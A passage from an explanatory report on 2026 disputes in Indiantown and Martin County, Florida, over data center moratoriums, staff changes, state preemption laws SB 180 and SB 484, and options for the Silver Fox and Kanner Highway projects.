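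Neither outlet reported who cast the one dissenting vote, but at least two of the three members elected in August must have voted to wait. Those three held a majority on the council, so the other members could not have imposed the delay on their own.

The new members had good reasons for caution. The village's attorney thought a pause would be illegal, while the county's attorney thought SB 484 might allow one. If the council had approved the resolution that night, Silver Fox could have pointed out in court that the village had ignored its own lawyer. A second opinion might help the village write a narrower measure, such as one using SB 484's 50-megawatt threshold, though it could not prevent a lawsuit.

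Indiantown had no hold on applications while it waited for the new opinion. Developers now knew that the council was seriously considering a pause, which gave them a reason to file quickly. The council could have limited this risk by setting a date for the opinion, but neither outlet reported that it did.

Some residents still left in good spirits. Although Loeb had just promised to sue over a pause, Miller thought both sides agreed that one was needed.

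### A new manager and a departing attorney

At the same meeting, the council voted 3-2 to fire Taryn Kryzda, the village manager. Dowling argued for firing her, saying that she was on record as being "in support," apparently of data centers, and that the staff needed to follow the new council's direction. Other members said they had no confidence in her, WPTV reported.

Kryzda's reported comments are milder than Dowling's description. In July, WQCS quoted her warning that the state might withhold money from a village that defied it. She was arguing more against an illegal pause than for data centers, though she may have gone further elsewhere. A council can also reasonably want a manager who shares its goals, because the manager directs the staff who review applications and draft ordinances.

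The vote is consistent with a split between the three new members and the other two, but the outlets did not report individual votes.

Vose was leaving too. He had resigned on August 18, election day, and September 1 was his last meeting. He recommended that the council hire the law firm Weiss Serota, which had represented 25 cities and counties in their lawsuit against SB 180. Few firms knew the law better, but the firm's clients in that case had complained about how much SB 180 stopped them from doing, and Indiantown needed a lawyer who could argue that the law still allowed a pause. The firm could hold both views without contradiction, but an opponent would probably have quoted the earlier complaint.

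The council appointed Mike Giardino interim manager to replace Kryzda. The neighboring city of Stuart had fired him on August 24, less than four months after he took the job. He told WPTV that "a few of the council members" had invited him to the meeting because they knew of his situation, so at least some members had a replacement in mind before they voted.

Stuart's commissioners had not accused Giardino of wrongdoing. Campbell Rich, who made the motion to fire him, said he meant no criticism of Giardino's work, according to WQCS's *Stuart commission fires city manager; Appoints new mayor in leadership shake up* (2026). Rich wanted to bring back the previous manager, Mike Mortell, because the city had gone three years without a state allocation and he thought Mortell could repair its relationship with local legislators. That problem began years before Giardino arrived, so he could hardly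 have caused it. Vice Mayor Laura Giobbi called the firing political and noted that Giardino had once run LaGuardia Airport in New York.

Rich's reasoning was still relevant to Indiantown, which depended on state money far more than Stuart did. The village's new manager had spent most of his career in the Navy and at airports and had little time to get to know the legislators who decided on its grants. Giardino argued that running an airport was much like running a small city, with the same budgeting and personnel work. That experience would have helped with the village's daily work, but less with a dispute over Florida zoning law.

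The changes made a moratorium politically more likely but harder to prepare. Dipaolo, Kryzda and Vose had all warned against a pause in July, and by the end of the meeting none of them held the same post. Vose and Kryzda also knew the village's code, its pending projects and what officials had told developers. Their successors would have to learn all of this before they could write an ordinance or defend one in court, while the remaining staff continued to process applications.

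Giardino promised to be open with residents and said the council had heard them "loud and clear." Jackson Brown welcomed the change but said Giardino could leave too if he did not follow the council's instructions. By September 14 the council had approved a contract for Giardino to serve at least six months (Breckenridge, 2026, *Indiantown approves contract for interim village manager*).

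## Martin County's one-year moratorium and the Kanner Highway application

### A rezoning in Hobe Sound

About three weeks after the August 25 vote to prepare a moratorium, Martin County's commissioners faced a zoning dispute in Hobe Sound, an unincorporated community in the southeast of the county. The original application would have allowed heavier industrial uses, according to *Martin County rezoning vote draws data center concerns in Hobe Sound* (Breckenridge, 2026). Residents who feared a data center spoke against it, and the commissioners settled on a compromise.

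The commissioners had leverage because the applicant needed them to approve a rezoning. Rejecting part of a rezoning request leaves the existing rules in place, so it does not violate SB 180's ban on stricter rules. The law also lets owners accept stricter terms in their own applications. Unlike a moratorium, a zoning district's list of uses does not expire. Indiantown had a similar opportunity with Tesoro Groves in April, but its council approved an agreement that allows data processing centers.

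A county gets this opportunity only when an owner asks for new zoning. It needs another tool, such as a moratorium, for land where the current zoning already allows a data center.

### The vote on October 27

Many of the residents who spoke before the final vote on the moratorium opposed a data center proposed for western Kanner Highway. They told the commissioners that it was too close to homes and schools, according to WJNO's *Another Florida County Votes To Approve Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Others asked for more study of how data centers affect surrounding communities. The commissioners adopted the moratorium 4-0, but it did not stop the Kanner Highway project because the developer had already applied.

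DeSoto County's moratorium had also exempted a pending project. County Commissioner J.C. Deriso said the commission had lost trust over the data center issue, Suncoast Searchlight reported. Martin County risked losing the trust of residents who had asked for a pause because of the Kanner Highway project and then learned that the pause did not cover it.

WJNO reported that the moratorium lasts "up to one year," which suggests that the commissioners could lift it early if they finished permanent rules. Its scope is less clear, because WJNO described a halt on large-scale AI data centers, while Sutton described one on data centers in general. The difference could matter in court because of SB 484's 50-megawatt threshold. A limit based on AI would also be hard to enforce, because an operator can use the same building, and often the same computers, for AI one month and other work the next.

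One of the five commissioners did not vote, and nobody voted no. Stacey Hetherington, who had opposed the August motion, therefore either supported the moratorium or did not vote. Supporting it would have been consistent with her earlier position, because in August she had asked for a presentation before the county committed itself, and staff had since had two months to prepare one. Her term ended in November, so her successor will take part in any vote on the Kanner Highway project.

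An opponent looking for a procedural flaw might first check when the hearings were held. State law requires two public hearings on a county ordinance that changes the list of permitted uses, at least one of them after 5 p.m. on a weekday. A county can skip the evening hearing only if a majority plus one of its commissioners agree, which in Martin County means four. Sutton's story on the October 27 vote appeared at 2:23 p.m., so the vote took place before 5 p.m., and the first hearing had to be in the evening unless the commissioners had voted to waive the rule. In *City of Sanibel v. Buntrock* (1981), a Florida appeals court held a city's building moratorium to the notice rules for zoning changes, so a court could well apply the county version of those rules here.

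### The project on Kanner Highway

Kanner Highway runs southwest from Stuart toward Lake Okeechobee and passes through Tesoro Groves, so the two proposals are easy to confuse. Indiantown controls zoning at Tesoro Groves, while the Kanner Highway developer applied to the county.

Reports disagree about the size of the project. Hussey (2026), in *'We need answers'*, put it at 1.6 million square feet on November 20 and said it was near an elementary school. Breckenridge put it at nearly 1 million on December 2. One figure might cover a first phase and the other the full plan, or the developer might have reduced the project in between. If the developer did reduce it, the county could argue that a substantially different plan is a new application, which the moratorium would block.

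The size also affects how much power and water the project might need. Opponents' estimate for Project Tango, in Palm Beach County, works out to roughly 500 megawatts per million square feet. At that density, the smaller version of the Kanner Highway project would draw a little under 500 megawatts and the larger one about 800. If evaporation removed all the heat, the larger version would use about 2.8 million more gallons of water a day than the smaller one. These are rough comparisons, and a closed-loop design would use far less water. But even at a tenth of Tango's density, the smaller version would need nearly 50 megawatts, so the state's rules for large customers would probably apply to either version.

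The location may help the developer get that power, because the project could qualify for FPL's special terms for large customers near Tesoro if the site is close enough. The smaller version would use about a sixth of the 3,000 megawatts that FPL has set aside for its three special zones, and the larger one more than a quarter. At the Tesoro price, FPL would require a 500-megawatt customer with a good credit rating to guarantee about $350 million in generation charges. To get the data center built, the developer would therefore need both county approval and a customer able to make that commitment.

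Hussey reported that residents raised health and environmental concerns in November and asked whether they would have any say in the approval. They may have trouble finding out who would use the building because SB 484 still allows some secrecy early on, although a zoning application is ordinarily a public record.

### When the developer applied

WJNO reported that the developer had submitted its request before "an earlier initial vote," apparently the first reading of the moratorium. Breckenridge reported that the request came before the October 27 second reading. Both can be true, but WJNO's account is more specific. State law requires at least ten days between the two hearings on a change to permitted uses, so if WJNO is right and the county followed that schedule, the developer had applied by about October 17.

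The more important date may be August 25, when the commissioners told staff to prepare a moratorium. Breckenridge later described the project as submitted "just before" the pause took effect, which suggests that the developer applied after August 25. If so, the county could have argued under *Smith v. City of Clearwater* that a change to its rules was already pending and that the application had to wait. That argument would have been far from certain to succeed, because a direction to staff only starts work on an ordinance, and SB 180 might have made the ordinance itself invalid.

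The county instead kept the application under review. Breckenridge reported that the project "met requirements," presumably the requirements for filing, since the county had not approved a data center. A complete application helps a developer because it starts the state's deadlines for a decision.

A hold on new applications in August, like Palm Beach County's, might have prevented the problem, but it would have carried its own risk under SB 180.

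The filing date also means that the commissioners may have to rule on the project residents are most worried about before they know much more about data centers. If this application was complete by October 27, the state's 180-day deadline for applications that need a public hearing would fall around April 25, 2027, unless the developer agreed to an extension. The state's independent study of large data centers is not due until July 1. The moratorium gives the county up to a year to learn about data centers and write rules for them, but the county may have only half that time to rule on this application.

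### Who decides

Under Martin County's *Development Review Procedures*, development orders include decisions on building permits, site plans, plats (maps that divide land into lots), variances, special exceptions, clearing permits and changes to the zoning atlas (the county's official zoning map). A large project can need several of these decisions, and residents have more influence over some than others.

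If the property's current zoning does not allow a data center, the developer needs a rezoning, which the commissioners must vote on after a public hearing. If the zoning does allow one, the main decision is probably the site plan. Elected boards commonly decide site plans for projects this large, while staff issue building and clearing permits based on written standards. Since July 2025, state law has also required that staff, rather than the commissioners, decide whether to approve plats, so the commissioners cannot block a project by rejecting its plat.

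Even with a public hearing, the commissioners cannot vote however they like. In *Board of County Commissioners of Brevard County v. Snyder* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court treated the rezoning of a particular property as quasi-judicial, meaning that commissioners must apply existing standards to evidence, somewhat as judges do. Under *Snyder*, even if an owner shows that a rezoning fits the comprehensive plan and meets the county's procedural requirements, the county can keep the old zoning if it shows that doing so serves a legitimate public purpose. Courts also treat site plan decisions as quasi-judicial, but the commissioners have less discretion over them because the zoning already allows the use.

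Residents can therefore have a say, but Florida courts do not treat general opposition as evidence, even when hundreds of people express it. Courts can accept a neighbor's testimony about things the neighbor has seen, such as flooding on the road or traffic outside the school at dismissal. Residents would probably need an engineer to testify about noise or groundwater.

### Ways to stop it

Breckenridge reported that by December 2 the commissioners were exploring options to stop the project. They have several under Florida law. Amending the moratorium to cover applications already filed is the most direct, but also the riskiest.

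On August 31, the city commission of North Port, on Florida's Gulf Coast, gave initial approval, 4-1, to an 18-month moratorium that would also freeze final approval of a pending 896,000-square-foot data center, according to Doleatto (2026), in *North Port Advances 18-Month Data Center Moratorium*. That project is similar in size to the smaller version of the Kanner Highway project. Hundreds of people attended the hearing, and most of the speakers opposed data centers.

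Martin County would be in a weaker position than North Port if it now amended its moratorium to freeze the pending application. North Port's ordinance included the freeze from the beginning, while Martin County adopted a moratorium, told the public that the application would go forward, and kept reviewing it. The developer could argue that it spent money on engineering and legal work because of that assurance. It could also argue that the amendment was a stricter rule aimed at a single applicant, and ask for an immediate injunction under SB 180. The county would have to hold two more hearings while the deadline for a decision approached.

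Denying the application under the existing rules is safer because it adds no new restriction, which avoids most of the SB 180 problem. The county would need a specific reason, such as a conflict with the comprehensive plan, inadequate water or sewer capacity, or a failure to meet the code's standards for drainage or compatibility with neighbors. State law requires a written denial to cite the rule behind it. The developer could then ask a circuit court to review the decision. The court would consider whether the county held a fair hearing, applied the correct law and had enough evidence, but would not decide for itself whether a data center belongs on Kanner Highway.

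If commissioners publicly look for ways to stop a particular project and later decide on its application, the developer can argue that the hearing was unfair because they had made up their minds before hearing any evidence. Commissioners may ask their attorney what powers they have and still take part in the hearing. But if they promised residents that they would defeat the project, the developer could use that promise as evidence of bias.

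The county could also bargain, as it did in Hobe Sound. A developer might agree to a smaller building, a binding cap on water use, a noise limit at the property line or a greater distance from the school. This would not satisfy residents who want no data center, but it could address the most serious harms with little risk that the developer would sue.

The moratorium gives the county some leverage in those talks. When Silver Fox 606 withdrew its first plan in Indiantown in April, it was free to submit another in September. If the Kanner Highway developer withdraws, or the county denies its application, the moratorium could keep it from submitting a new one until late October 2027, and the new application might then face stricter rules. A developer with a customer waiting would probably accept expensive conditions to avoid that delay.

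### If the county approves it

Neighbors could still sue if the commissioners approved the project. State law lets people harmed by a development order challenge it as inconsistent with the comprehensive plan, usually within 30 days. The best-known example is a Martin County case, *Pinecrest Lakes v. Shidel* (2001), in which a homeowner challenged apartments that the county had approved next to single-family houses. The developer kept building during the case. The courts found that the apartments violated the county's plan, and an appeals court upheld an order to tear down the finished buildings.

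That precedent should worry anyone financing a data center near a school and houses, because a lender could lose far more on a data center than on a few apartment buildings. To rely on it, residents would have to identify a conflict with the plan, since disliking the project is not enough. The losing side in such a case can owe the winner's attorney fees.

The developer's best argument is that it applied before the pause, its application met the county's requirements, and the county told the public that review would continue. SB 180 strengthens the developer's position against any new restriction. But the developer is not entitled to approval, because the project still has to meet the standards that were already in place. The county therefore has a better chance of stopping the project, or at least changing it, by carefully enforcing its existing code than by trying to bring the project under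 the moratorium.

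## Indiantown's return to the moratorium, September to November 2026

### The "waterless" Silver Fox

Silver Fox 606 held an open house on the evening of September 21, about three weeks after Indiantown's council put off a moratorium. Silver Fox's attorney, Ethan Loeb, had offered to hold the event if the council waited. He had also said that the end user would come to the village and answer questions. Adam Kramer, whom WIOD described as the project's executive, hosted the open house. It is unclear whether anyone from the end user attended, or whether residents learned that company's name.

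Kramer said the data center would create jobs and tax revenue and was "not using Indiantown water." He also called it waterless, which is a stronger claim, because a data center could avoid the village's water and still pump from its own wells or truck water in. The staff would still need water for drinking and toilets, but probably only a few thousand gallons a day. Kramer most likely meant that the cooling system would not evaporate water. If so, the new design resolves the most serious objection to the first plan, since evaporative cooling for even a 100-megawatt data center would need more water than the village has to spare.

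A promise at an open house does not bind Silver Fox. To hold the company to it, the village would need to write a limit on water use into the site plan approval or a separate agreement.

The new plan is also smaller. Kramer had reduced the size of the building and would use less of the 606 acres, but the new floor area is unconfirmed. The original floor area is also uncertain, with one figure at 2 million square feet and another, from Inside Climate News, at 2.2 million.

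Cutting the floor area may not reduce the demand for power, because an operator can fit more computers into a smaller building, especially with liquid cooling. The effect on wildlife is just as hard to infer from the cut. WPTV had reported that the first plan called for building on 200 acres of wetlands. About 376 acres of the property are not wetland, so a smaller campus could avoid the wetlands entirely, but only if Silver Fox moved the buildings to the dry land.

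### Heat, noise and the residents' response

Solache (2026), in *Indiantown 'Project Silver Fox' data center plan returns with changes*, called the changes "significant" but reported that many people were still concerned. One resident at the open house called the project "a money grab, a land grab." Others feared heat and noise. The crowd was not a fair sample of the village, because people who oppose a project are more likely to attend its open house. Several residents had spoken in favor of data centers on September 1.

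Waterless cooling could make both heat and noise worse, so the worries about them deserve attention. A waterless system releases all its heat into the surrounding air, so it has to move much more air than a cooling tower does. That takes more fans or faster ones, which generally make more noise. To remove 100 megawatts of heat while warming the air by 18 degrees Fahrenheit, the fans would have to move about 300,000 cubic feet of air every second.

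The heat would be noticeable mainly near the equipment. Spread evenly over 606 acres, 100 megawatts is about 41 watts per square meter, roughly a fifth of the average sunlight on the same land over day and night. Wind would dilute the heat further before it reached most homes. But at 1,000 megawatts, a rough guess for the first plan, the heat would be about twice the average sunlight, so the question needs a study before anyone dismisses it. Silver Fox could answer much of it by disclosing the project's power demand, the number and type of fans, and their distance from the nearest houses.

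No cooling system would satisfy residents who think the whole project is a land grab. They cared most about whether the council could still stop the project, which depended partly on when Silver Fox had applied.

### Whether Silver Fox has a pending application

The date of the new application is unconfirmed. WIOD's headline on September 22 called the proposal "re-submitted," which suggests that Silver Fox had filed it by then. Solache wrote only that the plan was "back before the public," which could refer to the open house, and developers often hold such meetings before they file. Silver Fox might also have filed earlier. A resident told the council in late August that two data center proposals had advanced in the village's review process on August 24, and one of them might have been Silver Fox's, though nobody publicly identified either.

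The first application no longer helps the company, because Silver Fox withdrew it in April, as WPTV reported, and had to start again.

If Silver Fox did file by September 22, it has a pending application and a fairly good argument for keeping the old rules. Under *Smith v. City of Clearwater*, the village would have to show that officials were already working on the moratorium. Martin County's commissioners had ordered a proposal in August, but Indiantown's council considered doing so on September 1 and voted to wait. The request for a legal opinion shows that council members were interested in a moratorium, but it is weaker evidence of a pending change than an instruction to draft one. The delay allowed a more careful decision, but it may also have made the moratorium harder to apply to Silver Fox.

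The village's position improved once staff began to write the ordinance, because an application filed after that point would be much easier to hold. Staff had begun by late October at the latest, since Breckenridge reported on October 26 that the council had scheduled the two readings.

A complete application would also start the state's time limit for a decision. If it started on September 22 and the plan needed a public hearing, the village would have until about March 21, 2027, to decide, unless Silver Fox agreed to more time. An application with missing documents would not start the time limit, so it may not have started even if Silver Fox filed in September.

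### The new legal advice

The council had said it would wait for an opinion from an interim village attorney. The attorney's name and the content of the opinion are unconfirmed. Wade Vose had recommended the firm Weiss Serota when he left, but the council may not have hired it.

In July, Vose had told the council that a pause of any length would violate SB 180, WQCS reported. Eight weeks after the September vote, the council put an ordinance on its calendar. The new attorney most likely thought the village could defend one, or at least that the risk was worth taking. But the council could also have gone ahead against advice, since three of its five members were new and the county was about to adopt its own pause. The county's vote, which Sutton reported as 4-0, came the day after the village's schedule became public.

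The history of SB 484 would have given an attorney only a little support for a pause. A Florida Senate committee's summary of an early version described the bill as "specifying that local governments maintain authority" over planning and land development regulations for large electricity customers, so the local planning language was in the bill from an early stage. But the summary also uses the word "maintain," which opponents of a pause rely on.

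The members had wanted what Garcia (2026), in *Indiantown council votes against pausing data center projects*, called "lawsuit-proof legal language." No wording can prevent a lawsuit, but a good draft can remove the easier arguments against a moratorium by stating the village's reasons, defining the data centers it covers and setting an end date. Indiantown had better reasons to cite than most places, because it had already told the state that its water system was "obsolete and failing." A waterless design weakens that reason for Silver Fox in particular, so an ordinance that also cited noise, power lines and emergency services would be easier to defend.

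### From a resolution to an ordinance

The council took up an ordinance instead of a resolution, which was the biggest confirmed change between September and November. It scheduled the two readings for November 5 and November 19.

This took longer but removed one of the developers' best procedural arguments. The village's two hearings were 14 days apart, more than the ten days state law requires. The law also requires the first hearing to be at least seven days after the first advertisement, so the village had to publish its notice by October 29.

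The longer process had a drawback. SB 180 also covers proposed rules, so the village gave Silver Fox a specific proposal to challenge when it put an ordinance to a first reading. In September, Silver Fox could have pointed only to a resolution that the council had declined to pass.

Breckenridge (2026), in *Indiantown moves forward moratorium, new committee for data centers*, reported on November 10 that the council had advanced both measures and would vote on them on November 19. The vote count from the moratorium's first reading on November 5 is unconfirmed, as are the ordinance's definition of a data center, its duration and its exemptions.

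If the council chose the usual 12 months and adopted the ordinance on November 19, the moratorium would last until about November 19, 2027. SB 180's ban on stricter rules ends on October 1, 2027, which would leave the village seven weeks to propose and adopt permanent standards, compared with four for Martin County. That is enough time for two readings and the required notices if staff have a draft ready, but it leaves little room for a postponed meeting or a dispute over the wording.

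### The data center committee

The committee's membership, task and powers are also unconfirmed. A committee would fit requests from members of both the old and the new council. In July, Karen Onsager asked for a workshop with outside experts, and in August, Janet Hernandez asked for one on large developments. A committee could do the same work over several months, including checking a developer's figures for water, noise and tax revenue before the council has to rely on them.

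The committee would also be legally safer than the moratorium. SB 180 does not stop a village from studying data centers, so the committee could continue even if a judge suspended the moratorium. The council would lose that advantage if it required developers to get the committee's approval, or even to meet with it, before their applications could move forward. A developer could then argue that the committee is a more burdensome review procedure, which SB 180 also forbids.

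The committee's task would affect how much of its work residents could see. Florida's open meetings law generally requires advance notice and public access when an advisory committee makes recommendations to elected officials, but courts have allowed an exception for committees that only gather facts. People in the village had complained about secrecy for months, so the council would do better to open every meeting, even if the law did not require it. It could also provide Spanish interpretation, since Linda Byczko had criticized the previous council for doing nothing in Spanish.

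The committee would have less influence over Silver Fox if that application is already under review. An advisory committee cannot vote on a site plan, and the council could use the committee's findings in its decision only after entering them into the hearing record and giving the developer a chance to respond.

### The November 19 votes and the threat to sue

The outcome of the November 19 votes is unconfirmed. The last confirmed news is Breckenridge's November 10 report that both measures had moved forward and were awaiting a vote. If all five members attended, the ordinance needed three votes, so the three members elected in August could have adopted it on their own. But at least two of those three had voted in September to wait, so they may not have done so.

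There is no confirmed report that Silver Fox 606 sued. Loeb had threatened a lawsuit if the council voted for a pause on September 1, but the council did not, so the company had little to challenge until the ordinance came back in November.

By then, SB 180 gave Silver Fox a strong position. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, wrote that the law's enforcement provisions have "teeth." If Silver Fox had sent written notice on November 5, the village would have had 14 days, until the second reading on November 19, to withdraw the measure without owing attorney fees. The council could have either adopted the moratorium or dropped it at that meeting.

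Silver Fox might also have had good reasons to wait. A lawsuit over a proposal becomes pointless if the council rejects the proposal. If the final ordinance exempts applications already filed, and Silver Fox filed in time, the moratorium could help the company by delaying its competitors.

### What the wording would mean for the two properties

How the ordinance treats Silver Fox and Tesoro Groves is also unconfirmed. The two owners are in different positions, so the same clause could stop one but not the other.

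| If the ordinance | Silver Fox | Tesoro Groves |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts applications already filed | Could go ahead if it filed in time | Would have to wait, unless FPL or a tenant has filed |
| Also freezes applications already filed | Would have to wait, and would have a strong reason to sue | Would have to wait |
| Covers only data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Would probably be covered, even at a fraction of its original size | Would be covered for a hyperscale data center but not for a small one |

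An exemption for filed applications would carry the least legal risk, but it would disappoint many of the people who had asked for a moratorium because it would exempt Silver Fox, the project they had been fighting since February. Martin County had already accepted the same tradeoff for a project on Kanner Highway.

At Tesoro Groves, the dispute would probably depend on the planned unit development (PUD) agreement that the council approved in April. Its list of uses, which includes data processing centers, comes from the village code. If the agreement refers to the code as amended over time, a moratorium that suspends data centers in the code would also suspend them at Tesoro Groves. If it fixed the list as of April, FPL could argue that the council had promised to allow a data center and could not withdraw that promise seven months later. The village would reply that FPL still had no approved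 site plan for one.

FPL has less reason than Silver Fox to fight a year's delay. In the spring, the village manager said that FPL was planning only a substation there. A moratorium on data centers would not ordinarily stop a substation, so FPL could spend the year building the electrical equipment that a data center would need, then apply for the data center when the moratorium ended.
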